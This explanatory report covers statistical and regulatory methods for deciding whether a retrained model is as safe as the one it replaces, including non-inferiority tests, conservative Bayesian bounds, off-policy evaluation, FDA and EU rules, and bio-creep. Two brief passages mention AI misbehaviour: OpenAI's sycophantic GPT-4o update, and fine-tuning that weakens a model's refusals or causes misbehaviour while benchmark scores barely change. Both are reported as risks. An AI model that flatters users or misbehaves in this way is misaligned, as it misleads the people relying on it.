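One remedy is to divide the 5% by twenty and test each hazard at 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%, but a test that would have detected a real loss 80% of the time now detects it only 37% of the time. This is usually a bad choice for a safety decision, because a false alarm takes some days of work to investigate, while a missed hazard can injure someone. The engineers could instead keep the 5% level and, when a test raises an alarm, repeat it on new scenes. An equally safe version would fail both tests for at least one hazard only about 5% of the time, and both tests would still detect that real loss 64% of the time.

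Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. A version that breaches one margin has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, whatever happens in the other nineteen, so requiring every test to pass doesn't make wrong approval more likely. It makes right approval very unlikely. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, an equally safe version passes all of them with a probability of

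0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%.

Raising the chance of passing every test to 80% requires almost 99% power in each. In the example with a 0.2-point margin, that means about 38,700 cases per hazard and more than 770,000 in total. Tests that share scenes are not independent, which usually makes passing them all somewhat more likely.

A factory that can't film that many scenes could test each of the four gravest hazards against its own margin and combine the other sixteen into one severity-weighted total. If each of these five tests had 95% power, an equally safe version would pass all of them 77% of the time, and each of the four gravest hazards would need about 27,000 cases. One of the sixteen lesser hazards could get worse without raising the total if others improved, so the engineers should still test each of them for harm.

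Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine many tests for harm into one. The pooled test adds up all the flips. The max-drop test takes the worst result and asks how bad the worst would be by chance. Fisher's method multiplies the *p*-values together and asks how small the product would be by chance. For the factory's two groups of scenes they give:

| Test | *p*-value for "worse somewhere" |
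|---|---|
| Pooled | Almost 1 |
| Max-drop | About 0.003 |
| Fisher's method | About 0.015 |

The pooled test misses the 20 new failures near people because the 195 repaired failures elsewhere outnumber them. The pooled test works best when an update makes everything slightly worse. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three p-values falls below 5%, which keeps the false alarm rate to at most 15%, and usually lower in their simulations.

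There is no agreed rule for making these choices. The open questions listed in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on updates to language models, include how to set thresholds for each category of risk and how to factor statistical confidence into the decision to accept an update.

### Zero failures

For the rarest hazards, the engineers may see no failures in either version. If the true probability of failure on demand is *p*, the chance of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

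*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. If 200 people a day step into the path of the factory's vehicles, collecting 30,000 demands takes 150 days, unless some of the old version's service history can count toward the total.

A model that only just meets the requirement, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 30,000 demands without a failure. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a model that fails about a tenth as often as the requirement allows.

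Finding no failures in either version is also weak evidence about which is safer. After 3,000 demands each without a failure, either version could still fail once in 1,000, and one could be many times worse than the other. The engineers can learn more from a measure that varies in every scene, such as the distance between the vehicle and the person once the vehicle has stopped. If the new version typically leaves 0.4 metres where the old one left 0.9, it is less safe even though nobody was hit. For such measures, Kübler and colleagues randomly swap the two versions' results within each case, thousands of times, and count how often the swapped data show a difference as large as the real one. This made better use of the data than converting each score to pass or fail.

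### Stress tests and simulators

Waiting for rare events wastes most of the testing time on easy scenes. In a stress test, engineers produce the difficult conditions on purpose and then, as with the slices of the test set, weight the results by how often those conditions occur:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of demands in condition *k*) × (failure rate in condition *k*).

Suppose one demand in 2,000 involves a person lying under a dim lamp, and the engineers run 3,000 such demands in a simulator. If the new version fails in 60 of them, or 2%, this condition adds 1 failure per 100,000 demands to the overall failure rate.

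The calculation is only as accurate as the shares. If the figure of 1 in 2,000 comes from five sightings among 10,000 demands, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 900. The sum also leaves out any condition that nobody listed, however dangerous it is. Engineers can sometimes compare two versions without knowing the shares. If the new version does worse than the old one in every stressed condition, it is worse for any set of shares.

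It is harder to know whether a failure in the simulator predicts a failure on the floor. Suppose the engineers rebuild 200 recorded scenes in the simulator, and both versions react to each rebuilt scene as they did to the recording. By the formula for zero failures, the simulator and the recordings could still disagree in up to 1.5% of scenes, or 150 in 10,000. That rate is far too high to support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000. The vehicle will also have braked correctly in most of the 200 scenes, so they reveal little about whether the simulator reproduces the vehicle's failures.

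A simulator can also be biased towards one version. If the engineers trained the new version partly on simulated images, it may fail in 1% of simulated scenes and 3% of real ones, while the old version fails in 2% of both. The new version then wrongly appears safer, and running more simulations only makes that result look more certain. Stress tests are better at finding failures than at proving there are none. If the engineers can reproduce a simulated miss with a dummy on the floor, it is solid evidence of a failure, however accurate the simulator is overall.

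### Testing a new decision policy on old logs

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. If the factory retrains the policy that decides when a vehicle slows at a blind corner, the logs record only the outcomes of the old policy's choices.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use such logs by weighting them. Each logged run receives a score for how well it went and a weight:

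weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action taken) / (old policy's probability of it).

Suppose the old rule slows at half of all corners, chosen at random. Runs where it slowed score 0.9 on average and the others 0.6, so the old rule averages 0.75. The new rule would slow 80% of the time. Runs where the old rule slowed therefore get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the others get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Although no vehicle has used the new rule yet, the weighted average gives its expected score, 0.84.

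The weights multiply over a run, so after ten corners, a run in which the vehicle slowed every time has a weight of 1.6¹⁰, about 110, while most runs have very little weight. The estimate then depends on a handful of logs, which makes it unreliable. If the old rule never took some action, the logs contain no information about that action's effects. For example, if a vehicle always brakes for a person, its logs don't show what would happen if it didn't, and nobody should randomize its braking to find out.

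The method's user sets a minimum performance and an error rate, such as 5%. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logs to find one promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower bound on that policy's performance. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use. As with the choice among several retrained networks, the logs used to choose a policy can't also be used to test it. Reusing them could double the error rate even with only two candidates.

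Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the bound. The first uses an inequality that holds for any distribution of scores, which makes its guarantee strict, but it needs the most data. The second assumes that the average is normally distributed. The third, the bootstrap, resamples the logs 2,000 times and needs the least data, but may exceed the stated error rate. They tested these on a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With the strict bound, they obtained approved improvements from 900 runs, or from 400 when the search stayed closer to the old policy. With the bootstrap, as few as 50 runs could be enough. Across this problem, a small grid puzzle and an advertising task built on real company data, the rate of wrong approvals stayed below 0.6%, while the allowed rate was 5%.

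These results are less encouraging for rare hazards. If a run scores 1 when nobody is hurt and 0 otherwise, the strict formula gives a bound of about 1 − 8.6/*n*, even when the new policy is identical to the old one and nobody is hurt in any run. Showing that injuries occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs would take about 86,000 runs without an injury, almost three times the number from the simple calculation. Differences between the policies increase that number. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that an earlier bound of the same type stayed near zero in its experiments, and that a tight one can take 10 million runs.

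Later methods change the policy less where there is little logged data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes an algorithm that departs from the old policy only in situations with enough data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the goal with an admissible loss and a confidence level, which is equivalent to non-inferiority. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a vehicle adopts a new driving policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. That rule allows for uncertainty about the new policy but treats the old one's score as exact. If the old policy's score came out too low by chance, the threshold for adopting the new one is too low.

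All of these methods assume that the future resembles the logs, so they can't use daytime logs to approve a policy for the night shift. The guarantee also covers only one approval. The 2015 paper gave an upper limit of twice the error rate for the chance of at least one bad policy over *k* updates, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this limit to *k* times the error rate. For ten updates at 5% each, the limit is 50%.

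## How far the old version's record supports the new one

Besides its test results, the old version has a service record. At 200 demands a day, the factory's vehicles meet 4,600 in 23 days. If they brake in time on every one, the engineers can be 99% confident that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 demands. It failed more often in the close-range test scenes, but the engineers had filmed extra difficult ones. A retrained version has no service record, and the factory would save weeks of trials if some of the old version's record could count as evidence for the new one.

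### "Proven in use"

A "proven in use" argument treats a product's past operation as evidence that it will be safe in the future. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, so the factory's record still counts for the brakes and the bumper, but not for a retrained network.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider the rule too strict. They argue that a small change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to work out how much less. Their argument suits an edit to a few lines of code better than retraining, which can alter many of a network's outputs.

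### Stating only what can be defended

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an engineer starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Few engineers could defend a complete prior for one system, let alone a joint prior for two. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, then use whichever prior compatible with those beliefs gives the worst result.

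Littlewood and colleagues apply this method to replacements. Let *c* be the engineers' confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and suppose they know the old version's probability of failure on demand, *p*. With probability *c*, the new version fails with a probability of at most *p*. With probability 1 − *c* it is worse, and because the engineers have stated nothing about how much worse, the worst prior assumes that it fails every time. The expected probability of failure is therefore at most

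*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*.

For *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.9, the expected failure rate is 0.1009. A 10% doubt about the update therefore raises the rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

Engineers never know *p* exactly. If they are only 99% confident that it is at most 0.001, they have to add that 1% doubt to the 10% doubt about the update. They can then be at least 89% confident that the new version meets the 0.001 limit, and the bound becomes

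0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111.

The old version's record contributes only through that 89%. If *c* is no larger than the doubt about the old version, the record contributes nothing, and the bound stays at 1 however many tests the new version passes.

This would happen with the new version the engineers have tested so far, which had 20 negative and 5 positive flips near people. If the engineers started by treating every share of negative flips as equally likely, these counts leave about a 0.1% probability that the new version is no worse there than the old one. The old version's record therefore can't support this new version. Suppose the engineers train another candidate that does at least as well as the old version in the same tests.

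### What testing adds

The bound falls quickly once the new version handles some demands without failing. The table shows the bound when engineers are 99% confident that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

| Demands without a failure | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.99 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
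| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

A single success rules out a version that fails every time, so the worst prior depends on the results. After ten successes, the worst prior assigns the 11% doubt to a failure probability of about 0.096. A version that bad would still pass all ten demands 37% of the time. After 1,000 successes, the worst prior assigns the doubt to a failure probability of about 0.002, which is too low to affect the expected value much.

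The bound never falls below 0.001, even with complete confidence in the update, because the engineers have claimed only that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is no worse. Both claims are true if both versions fail exactly once in 1,000 demands, and no number of successes can rule that out completely. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the formula 3/*n*, which uses no prior beliefs, gives a 95% limit of 0.0003. This limit measures something slightly different from an expected value, but by then a claim inherited from the old version is of little use.

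To lower the bound, the engineers have to state more about how good the old version might be. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor has a complete distribution for the old system's failure probability, with an average of 0.001 and a fair chance of much lower values. With *c* = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.00067 after 1,000 demands and 0.00026 after 10,000. It now levels off at about 0.0001, because the old system has a 10% chance of being better than that and, in the worst case, the 10% doubt about the update applies to exactly those cases.

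### Why the old version's distribution makes an optimistic prior

If an assessor is certain that the new version is better, using the old version's distribution as the new one's prior is cautious before any tests but becomes optimistic after successful tests.

Suppose the old version fails either once in 10 demands or once in 10,000, and the engineers consider these equally likely. The update is certain to do no harm, because it reduces a failure rate of one in 10 to one in 1,000 and leaves a rate of one in 10,000 unchanged. The new version then handles 1,000 demands without a failure.

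Engineers who use the old distribution conclude that a version failing once in 10 demands could not have passed 1,000 demands, so they expect a failure probability of 0.0001. But the update has improved the worse case to a version that fails once in 1,000 demands, which is harder to detect because it passes 1,000 demands 37% of the time. The correct expected value is 0.00036, more than three times as high.

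The error grows with the amount of testing. In another of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's average failure probability is again 0.001 and the assessor is certain of improvement. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000026, but using the old distribution directly would give 0.000009.

### Could the old version be perfect?

The bound can fall much further if the old version may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail. Suppose the engineers are 50% confident of this and 90% confident in the update. There is then at least a 40% chance (50% + 90% − 100%) that both beliefs are true, in which case both versions are perfect. The bound is then 0.00036 after 1,000 demands and 0.000037 after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

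Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, explain why anyone would claim some probability that a system is perfect. To be 99% sure that a system will survive 10,000 demands, an assessor needs its failure probability to be about one in a million per demand, which is very hard to show by testing. An assessor who is 99% confident that the system is perfect can be equally confident that it will survive any number of demands. Perfection is supported by a different kind of evidence, for instance that the design is simple enough for its developers to have got it right.

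This argument can't be made for a camera network, because its developers didn't write the rules it follows and nobody can check those rules by reading its weights. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state that software for autonomous vehicles cannot be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. In the factory's tests, the old version missed people in 10 of the 1,000 close-range scenes, and one genuine failure is enough to disprove perfection.

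The claim may be defensible for a simple device next to the network. Suppose the factory adds a laser scanner that cuts the power when anything enters a fixed zone in front of the vehicle. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier result by Littlewood and Rushby for a pair of this kind, in which either part can bring the system to safety:

probability that both fail ≤ (network's probability of failure) × (probability that the scanner is imperfect).

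If the network fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 5% chance that the scanner's design has a fault, the pair fails at most once in 20,000 demands. This is an upper bound because the formula assumes that a scanner with a design fault fails whenever the network does. The formula also assumes that, once both probabilities are known, a network failure doesn't make a scanner fault more likely. Retraining changes only the network's factor, so the evidence for the scanner carries over. The scanner's hardware failures and its needless stops in a convoy need separate calculations.

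### Grounds for confidence in an update

The engineers still need a value for *c*. Salako and colleagues examine several reasons to believe a change is an improvement, and some apply to retraining more than others.

| Reason | Why the new system should be no worse | What could go wrong | Does it apply to retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed defect | Failures caused by the defect stop | The fix introduces a new defect | Partly, since new failures can appear anywhere |
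| An added independent monitor | The monitor can only prevent failures | The combined design has a fault | No, unless the old version keeps running too |
| A better development process | Its products are better on average | This product is unusually poor, or the old one was unusually good | Yes, this is the closest match |
| Easier operating conditions | Difficult demands become rarer | The engineers misjudge what is difficult | Only if the conditions really are easier |

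The argument for a monitor is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how good the old system was. If the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, it can't be more likely to fail than the old one. This argument fails for a retrained network because of negative flips, which are cases the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. It holds for missed people if the factory runs both versions and brakes when either detects someone, as long as the software that combines them works. Running both this way causes more false alarms.

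When programmers set out to fix a defect, Littlewood and colleagues suggest *c* = 0.5 as a cautious choice, since such attempts succeed more often than they make things worse. With the old version from the table, even this value gives a bound of about 0.0013 after 1,000 demands without a failure. Engineers who retrain a network to detect more crouching workers can perhaps claim the same value of *c* for those workers, but they have no comparable reason to claim it for people beside the dim racks, whom the new images don't show.

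Retraining on a larger dataset is most like using a better process, because each trained network is one of many that the same procedure could have produced. Suppose the larger dataset lowers the average miss rate from 1.0% to 0.9%, and individual training runs vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the variation is normally distributed, a randomly chosen new network is at least as good as a randomly chosen old one only 76% of the time. If the factory had picked the old version as the best of several candidates, the figure would be lower.

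A change in operating conditions can also weaken the case for an update. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of demands under dim lamps and 0.05% elsewhere. If 5% of daytime demands occur under dim lamps, it fails on about 0.1% of all daytime demands. If 80% of night demands do, it fails on about 0.8% of all night demands. The daytime record would therefore overstate the old version's safety at night, even without retraining. Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics applies equally to an unchanged system in a new environment, with *c* as the confidence that the new environment is no more demanding. They give Ariane 5 as a case where that belief was wrong.

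### Using the history of earlier updates

A developer who updates a model often could estimate *c* from past updates. Salako and colleagues recommend this kind of historical evidence, such as how often fixes to similar systems under similar approval procedures have reduced reliability.

Suppose none of the last 20 updates made the vehicle more dangerous. If each update is an independent draw from the same process, the 95% lower limit on the share of harmless updates is

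0.05^(1/20) = 0.86.

If one of the 20 updates made the model more dangerous, the limit falls to 0.78. Supporting *c* = 0.99 would take about 300 updates with no harmful ones, or almost six years of weekly releases.

The developer also has to know which past updates were harmless. Zhao and colleagues face the same problem when they use a company's earlier products to judge its development process. Nobody can be certain which of those products were perfect, because the only evidence is that they ran for a long time without failing. An update that made a rare hazard slightly worse would probably have passed its tests, and the developer would wrongly count it as harmless. If the developer recorded only average accuracy, the record can support a claim about average accuracy but can't provide a value of *c* for missed people.

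The past updates must also resemble the one under review. Twenty routine updates that added daytime images are poor evidence about an update that prepares the vehicle for night driving. And if the release process changes, for instance because the company drops a round of tests, the old success rate may no longer apply.

### When more successes reduce confidence

Salako and colleagues found that a longer record for the old version can make the new one harder to approve. In their example, a company that makes a self-driving car wants to be 95% confident that the car causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. The company begins with 90% confidence that the car meets a target a hundred times stricter. With that initial confidence alone, it needs 75.5 million miles without a fatal event.

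An old version's record, combined with 95% confidence that the new version is an improvement, can greatly reduce the new miles a company needs. If the old record is very short, however, the company needs more than 75.5 million new miles. The old record helps most when it is around 500 million miles long, depending on how the company states its beliefs. As the old record grows longer than that, the benefit shrinks, and the new miles required eventually grow without limit.

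This happens because the company has stated that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, but not how this depends on the old one's safety. The worst prior therefore includes a case where the old version is extremely safe and the new one just misses the requirement. Each further mile without a fatal event is evidence that the old version is extremely safe, so it gives this case more weight.

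Long series of tests on the new version can have a similar effect if the tests resemble each other. In Salako and Zhao (2022), *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, assessors allow a 5% chance that successes come in clusters. As successes accumulate, their worst-case confidence in a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 first rises, then falls towards zero. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first, so a system just worse than the limit has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether there are ten or a million. This explanation becomes more plausible as the run of successes grows.

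Repeated encounters with the same few workers could produce such clusters, so the engineers should vary the people, places and lighting. They should also check that their logs would have recorded a failure. The model Salako and Zhao use assumes a stable pattern of failures, and they acknowledge that it cannot represent an update that adds or removes faults.

### Failures in the record

If the vehicle fails during a trial and the engineers retrain the network, they can keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that this is more cautious than declaring the fault fixed and counting again from zero.

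If an assessor wants 99% confidence that the system will handle its next 46 demands, and their prior treats every failure probability as equally likely, they need to see 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 with one failure. When Salako and Muhammad keep only three broad facts from that prior and use the worst distribution that fits them, the totals rise to 46,861 and 52,320. These figures are so high partly because the assessor initially assigns only a 1 in 10,000 chance to the failure probability being below 1 in 10,000.

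For a retrained network, even assuming that the fix changed nothing may be too optimistic, because retraining on the failed scene can cause new failures.

### Is the method too pessimistic?

Few engineers would believe that a careful update could take a system from failing once in 1,000 demands to failing once in ten. Littlewood and colleagues accept that their method can give results too conservative to use directly in a safety case. They reply that a modest number of successful tests removes the most extreme results, as the table shows, and that engineers can lower the bound by stating what else they know about the old system.

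Salako and colleagues likewise expect readers to object to a prior in which the new version narrowly fails the requirement whenever the old one is superb. They suggest that engineers who get such a prior recheck their evidence, because they may have left out something they know or expressed it wrongly. The strange prior may also be an extreme form of a plausible one, in which case the engineers have no right to exclude it because its consequences are unwelcome. Salako and Muhammad similarly argue about failures that if an assessor's beliefs allow a disastrous result, the evidence behind those beliefs is too weak to rule it out.

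These replies are convincing as long as engineers add beliefs because they have evidence for them. But a team with a deadline will be tempted to keep adding beliefs until the bound is low enough. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose a form of belief because it gives the most favourable result. The factory's engineers can guard against this by writing down *c*, and their reasons for it, before calculating anything.

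The factory can use the method to check suppliers' claims, even if it never puts the bound in its own safety case. Suppose a supplier says that its old network fails once in 1,000 demands and concludes, without new tests, that its retrained network can be expected to fail no more than once in 500. Setting 1 − 0.999*c* equal to 0.002 gives *c* = 0.999. To support that confidence from its update history alone, the supplier would need about 3,000 comparable updates, none of which had made the network more dangerous.

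## Approving a series of updates

The factory's engineers expect to retrain the network every month as new images come in. If an assessor repeats the full approval each time, useful improvements reach the factory floor late. If someone only checks each version against the last one, the network can become more dangerous over a series of updates that each looked acceptable. Regulators have mostly addressed the delay, by letting developers get a plan of changes approved in advance. Statisticians have studied the gradual decline.

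### Change control plans in the United States

FDA's 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* reported that the agency had typically approved medical devices with "locked" learned models, which always give the same output for the same input. A later change could require a new review if it created or altered a risk of significant harm, changed a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affected performance. Retraining on new data usually met one of these conditions.

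A manufacturer can avoid these repeated reviews with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device for FDA review, and later changes that follow the plan need no new submission. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their impact. FDA's 2024 edition explains these parts in detail and calls them the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment.

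One of FDA's examples is software that watches patients in intensive care and raises an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. As StarFish Medical, a company that designs medical devices, summarizes it, the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within set non-inferiority margins. An entry in such a plan might look like this, with invented details:

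| Part of the plan | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain up to twice a year on new recordings from the same sensors and the same kinds of patient, to reduce false alarms. All hospitals get the same version, and staff install it by hand. |
| Protocol: data | Collect recordings from at least ten hospitals. Use each hospital either for training or for testing. |
| Protocol: retraining | Start when 5,000 new patient-days are available. Keep the network's design. |
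| Protocol: evaluation | Require fewer false alarms than before, and sensitivity at most 1 point below both the original and the last version. Test patients over 75 separately. |
| Protocol: release | Publish the new performance figures and track incidents by version. |
| Impact assessment | Staff will ignore fewer alarms, but the model may miss rare emergencies. Test a fixed set of rare cases before every release. |

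FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of its existing patients. The device's intended use must stay the same. The impact assessment compares the device with each change to the unmodified device, then considers how the changes affect each other and their combined effect. Changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together, as OpenAI suspected had happened with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

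Although the guidance isn't binding, a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan generally makes its device illegal to sell, and FDA can seize the device. If a new version fails the evaluation, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is reasonable after a fault in the test equipment, but a manufacturer that finds an unrelated cause after every failure gives a bad version extra chances to pass. If an unacceptable version passes a single test 5% of the time, it passes at least one of three independent tests 14% of the time.

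By the same logic, a plan for the factory vehicle could cover monthly retraining on new daytime images, but hardly the move to the night shift, which changes the conditions for which the engineers showed the vehicle to be safe.

### Planned and substantial changes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to carry out a conformity assessment before sale. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

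Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in service do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes. This resembles FDA's plan, but the Act has much less detail on how to test each new version.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

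The test for a substantial modification is whether the system still complies, but a system can get worse and still comply. In the shuttle example at the start, Update C increased both hazards by more than the margins but kept them under every ceiling. If the ceilings were the legal requirement, Update C would probably not be a substantial modification, even if nobody had planned it.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties and can use the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet them. The code's safety chapter is for the most capable models. It normally expects independent outside evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. A developer can omit these outside tests for a "similarly safe or safer model", which has to meet three conditions relative to a safe reference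 model:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

The reference model must either have passed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

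The condition on benchmarks makes the provision more suitable for a smaller or cheaper copy of an existing model than for a more capable successor. The third condition has a weakness, because a developer who hasn't looked for a difference won't know of one. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or make it misbehave in unrelated conversations while barely changing its benchmark scores. A developer could therefore meet all three conditions in good faith with a model that has become less safe.

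UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for road vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to a carrier inside a factory. It requires car manufacturers to have a certified system for managing updates. For every update, the manufacturer must determine and record whether the change affects anything that needed type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model. If it does, the manufacturer returns to the approval authority, which may extend the old approval or require a new one, and the identification number that the vehicle carries for its approved software changes too. If an over-the-air update fails during installation, the vehicle must restore the previous version or go into a safe state. The regulation is mainly about process and gives no method for deciding whether a retrained network is as safe as the one it replaces.

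### Which version is the reference

| Rules | What triggers a new review | What the new version is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's change control plans | A significant change that is not in the plan or does not follow it | The original version and the last modified one |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | The Act's requirements |
| EU code of practice | Failure to meet the conditions for a similarly safe or safer model | A safe reference model |
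| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects a type-approved system | The approved vehicle type |

Only FDA asks for a comparison with two versions. US law also limits which version can serve as the reference for a new device on the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as FDA cleared it, before any changes made under a plan. Otherwise, a series of changes that FDA never examined individually could become the standard for the next device. Once FDA has cleared the modified device in a later submission, that device can become the reference, so the standard can still move over several clearances.

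### How small losses add up

Drug-trial researchers call it bio-creep when quality gradually declines over a series of approvals, each of which required only that the new drug be not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, examine the same problem for learned models. They consider it more serious for software because updates are quick and easy to release.

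In their set-up, a new version is an acceptable replacement if it loses no more than a fixed margin on any measure and improves on at least one. Suppose the measures are sensitivity (here, the share of people for whom the vehicle brakes) and specificity (here, the share of harmless scenes in which it doesn't brake). Both start at 0.90, and the margin is 0.05. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

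| After update | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.9000 |
| 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 |
| 10 | 0.8375 | 0.8375 |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |

Each update is acceptable compared with the one before, because one measure falls by only half the allowed margin and the other improves. But every two consecutive updates lower both measures by a net 0.0125. After 20 updates, each measure has lost 0.25 and regained 0.125, so both have fallen from 0.90 to 0.775. The vehicle now misses 22.5% of people and brakes needlessly in 22.5% of harmless scenes, up from 10% in both cases.

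Each update in this example would pass even if unlimited test data removed all sampling error. Comparing each update with the original version would have exposed the decline at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures. If the rule contained only the margin and did not require a gain, no update would have failed this comparison until the seventh.

Such a decline can happen unintentionally. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may want a simpler or cheaper product that uses fewer inputs, may repeatedly fit its models too closely to the training data, or may train on data that no longer represent current patients. They also note that drug companies have modified products mainly to extend patents or to make comparison harder for competitors, so regulators can't assume that every change is meant as an improvement.

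### Comparing approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated several policies for approving updates automatically. "Blind" approves every update, and "Fixed" keeps the first version permanently. "Reset" tests each candidate against the last approved version and "Baseline" tests it against the first, both at a 5% error rate. Two other policies, BAC and BABR, require each candidate to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and they limit errors over the whole series.

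In one simulation, each candidate was slightly worse than the version in use, as in the example above. In another, candidates improved for the first 15 rounds, then switched between declining and improving every ten rounds. The table gives averages over 50 runs from the preprint *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The count of approved versions includes the first. Specificity was almost the same as sensitivity throughout.

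| Policy | Steady decline: versions approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: versions approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 0.788 | 1.0 | 0.697 |
| Blind | – | – | 99.0 | 0.711 |
| Reset (last version) | 9.9 | 0.715 | 3.7 | 0.801 |
| Baseline (first version) | 2.2 | 0.779 | 43.4 | 0.749 |
| BAC (all approved versions) | 2.0 | 0.778 | 2.9 | 0.799 |
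| BABR (all approved versions) | 1.9 | 0.777 | 2.9 | 0.799 |

The preprint leaves Blind out of the first simulation because Blind always ends with a useless model. In that simulation, Reset lost about 0.07 in sensitivity, while the policies that compared candidates with older versions lost about 0.01. In the second simulation, Baseline did badly because it compared candidates only with the first version. Once the model had improved well beyond that version, almost any candidate could beat it, including ones much worse than the model in use. Baseline therefore approved about 43 versions and lost part of the earlier gains, while Reset kept them.

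Comparing an update with both the first version and the one just before it, as FDA recommends, guards against each of these failures but can miss a decline from a better version in between. Suppose a single measure rises from 0.80 in version 1 to 0.90 in version 5, then falls to 0.86 in version 6 and 0.82 in version 7. With a margin of 0.05, version 7 passes against versions 1 and 6, although it is 0.08 worse than version 5. It would fail only if it were compared with version 5. FDA's 2024 edition comes close to requiring this comparison, since its example questions include how the manufacturer will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version".

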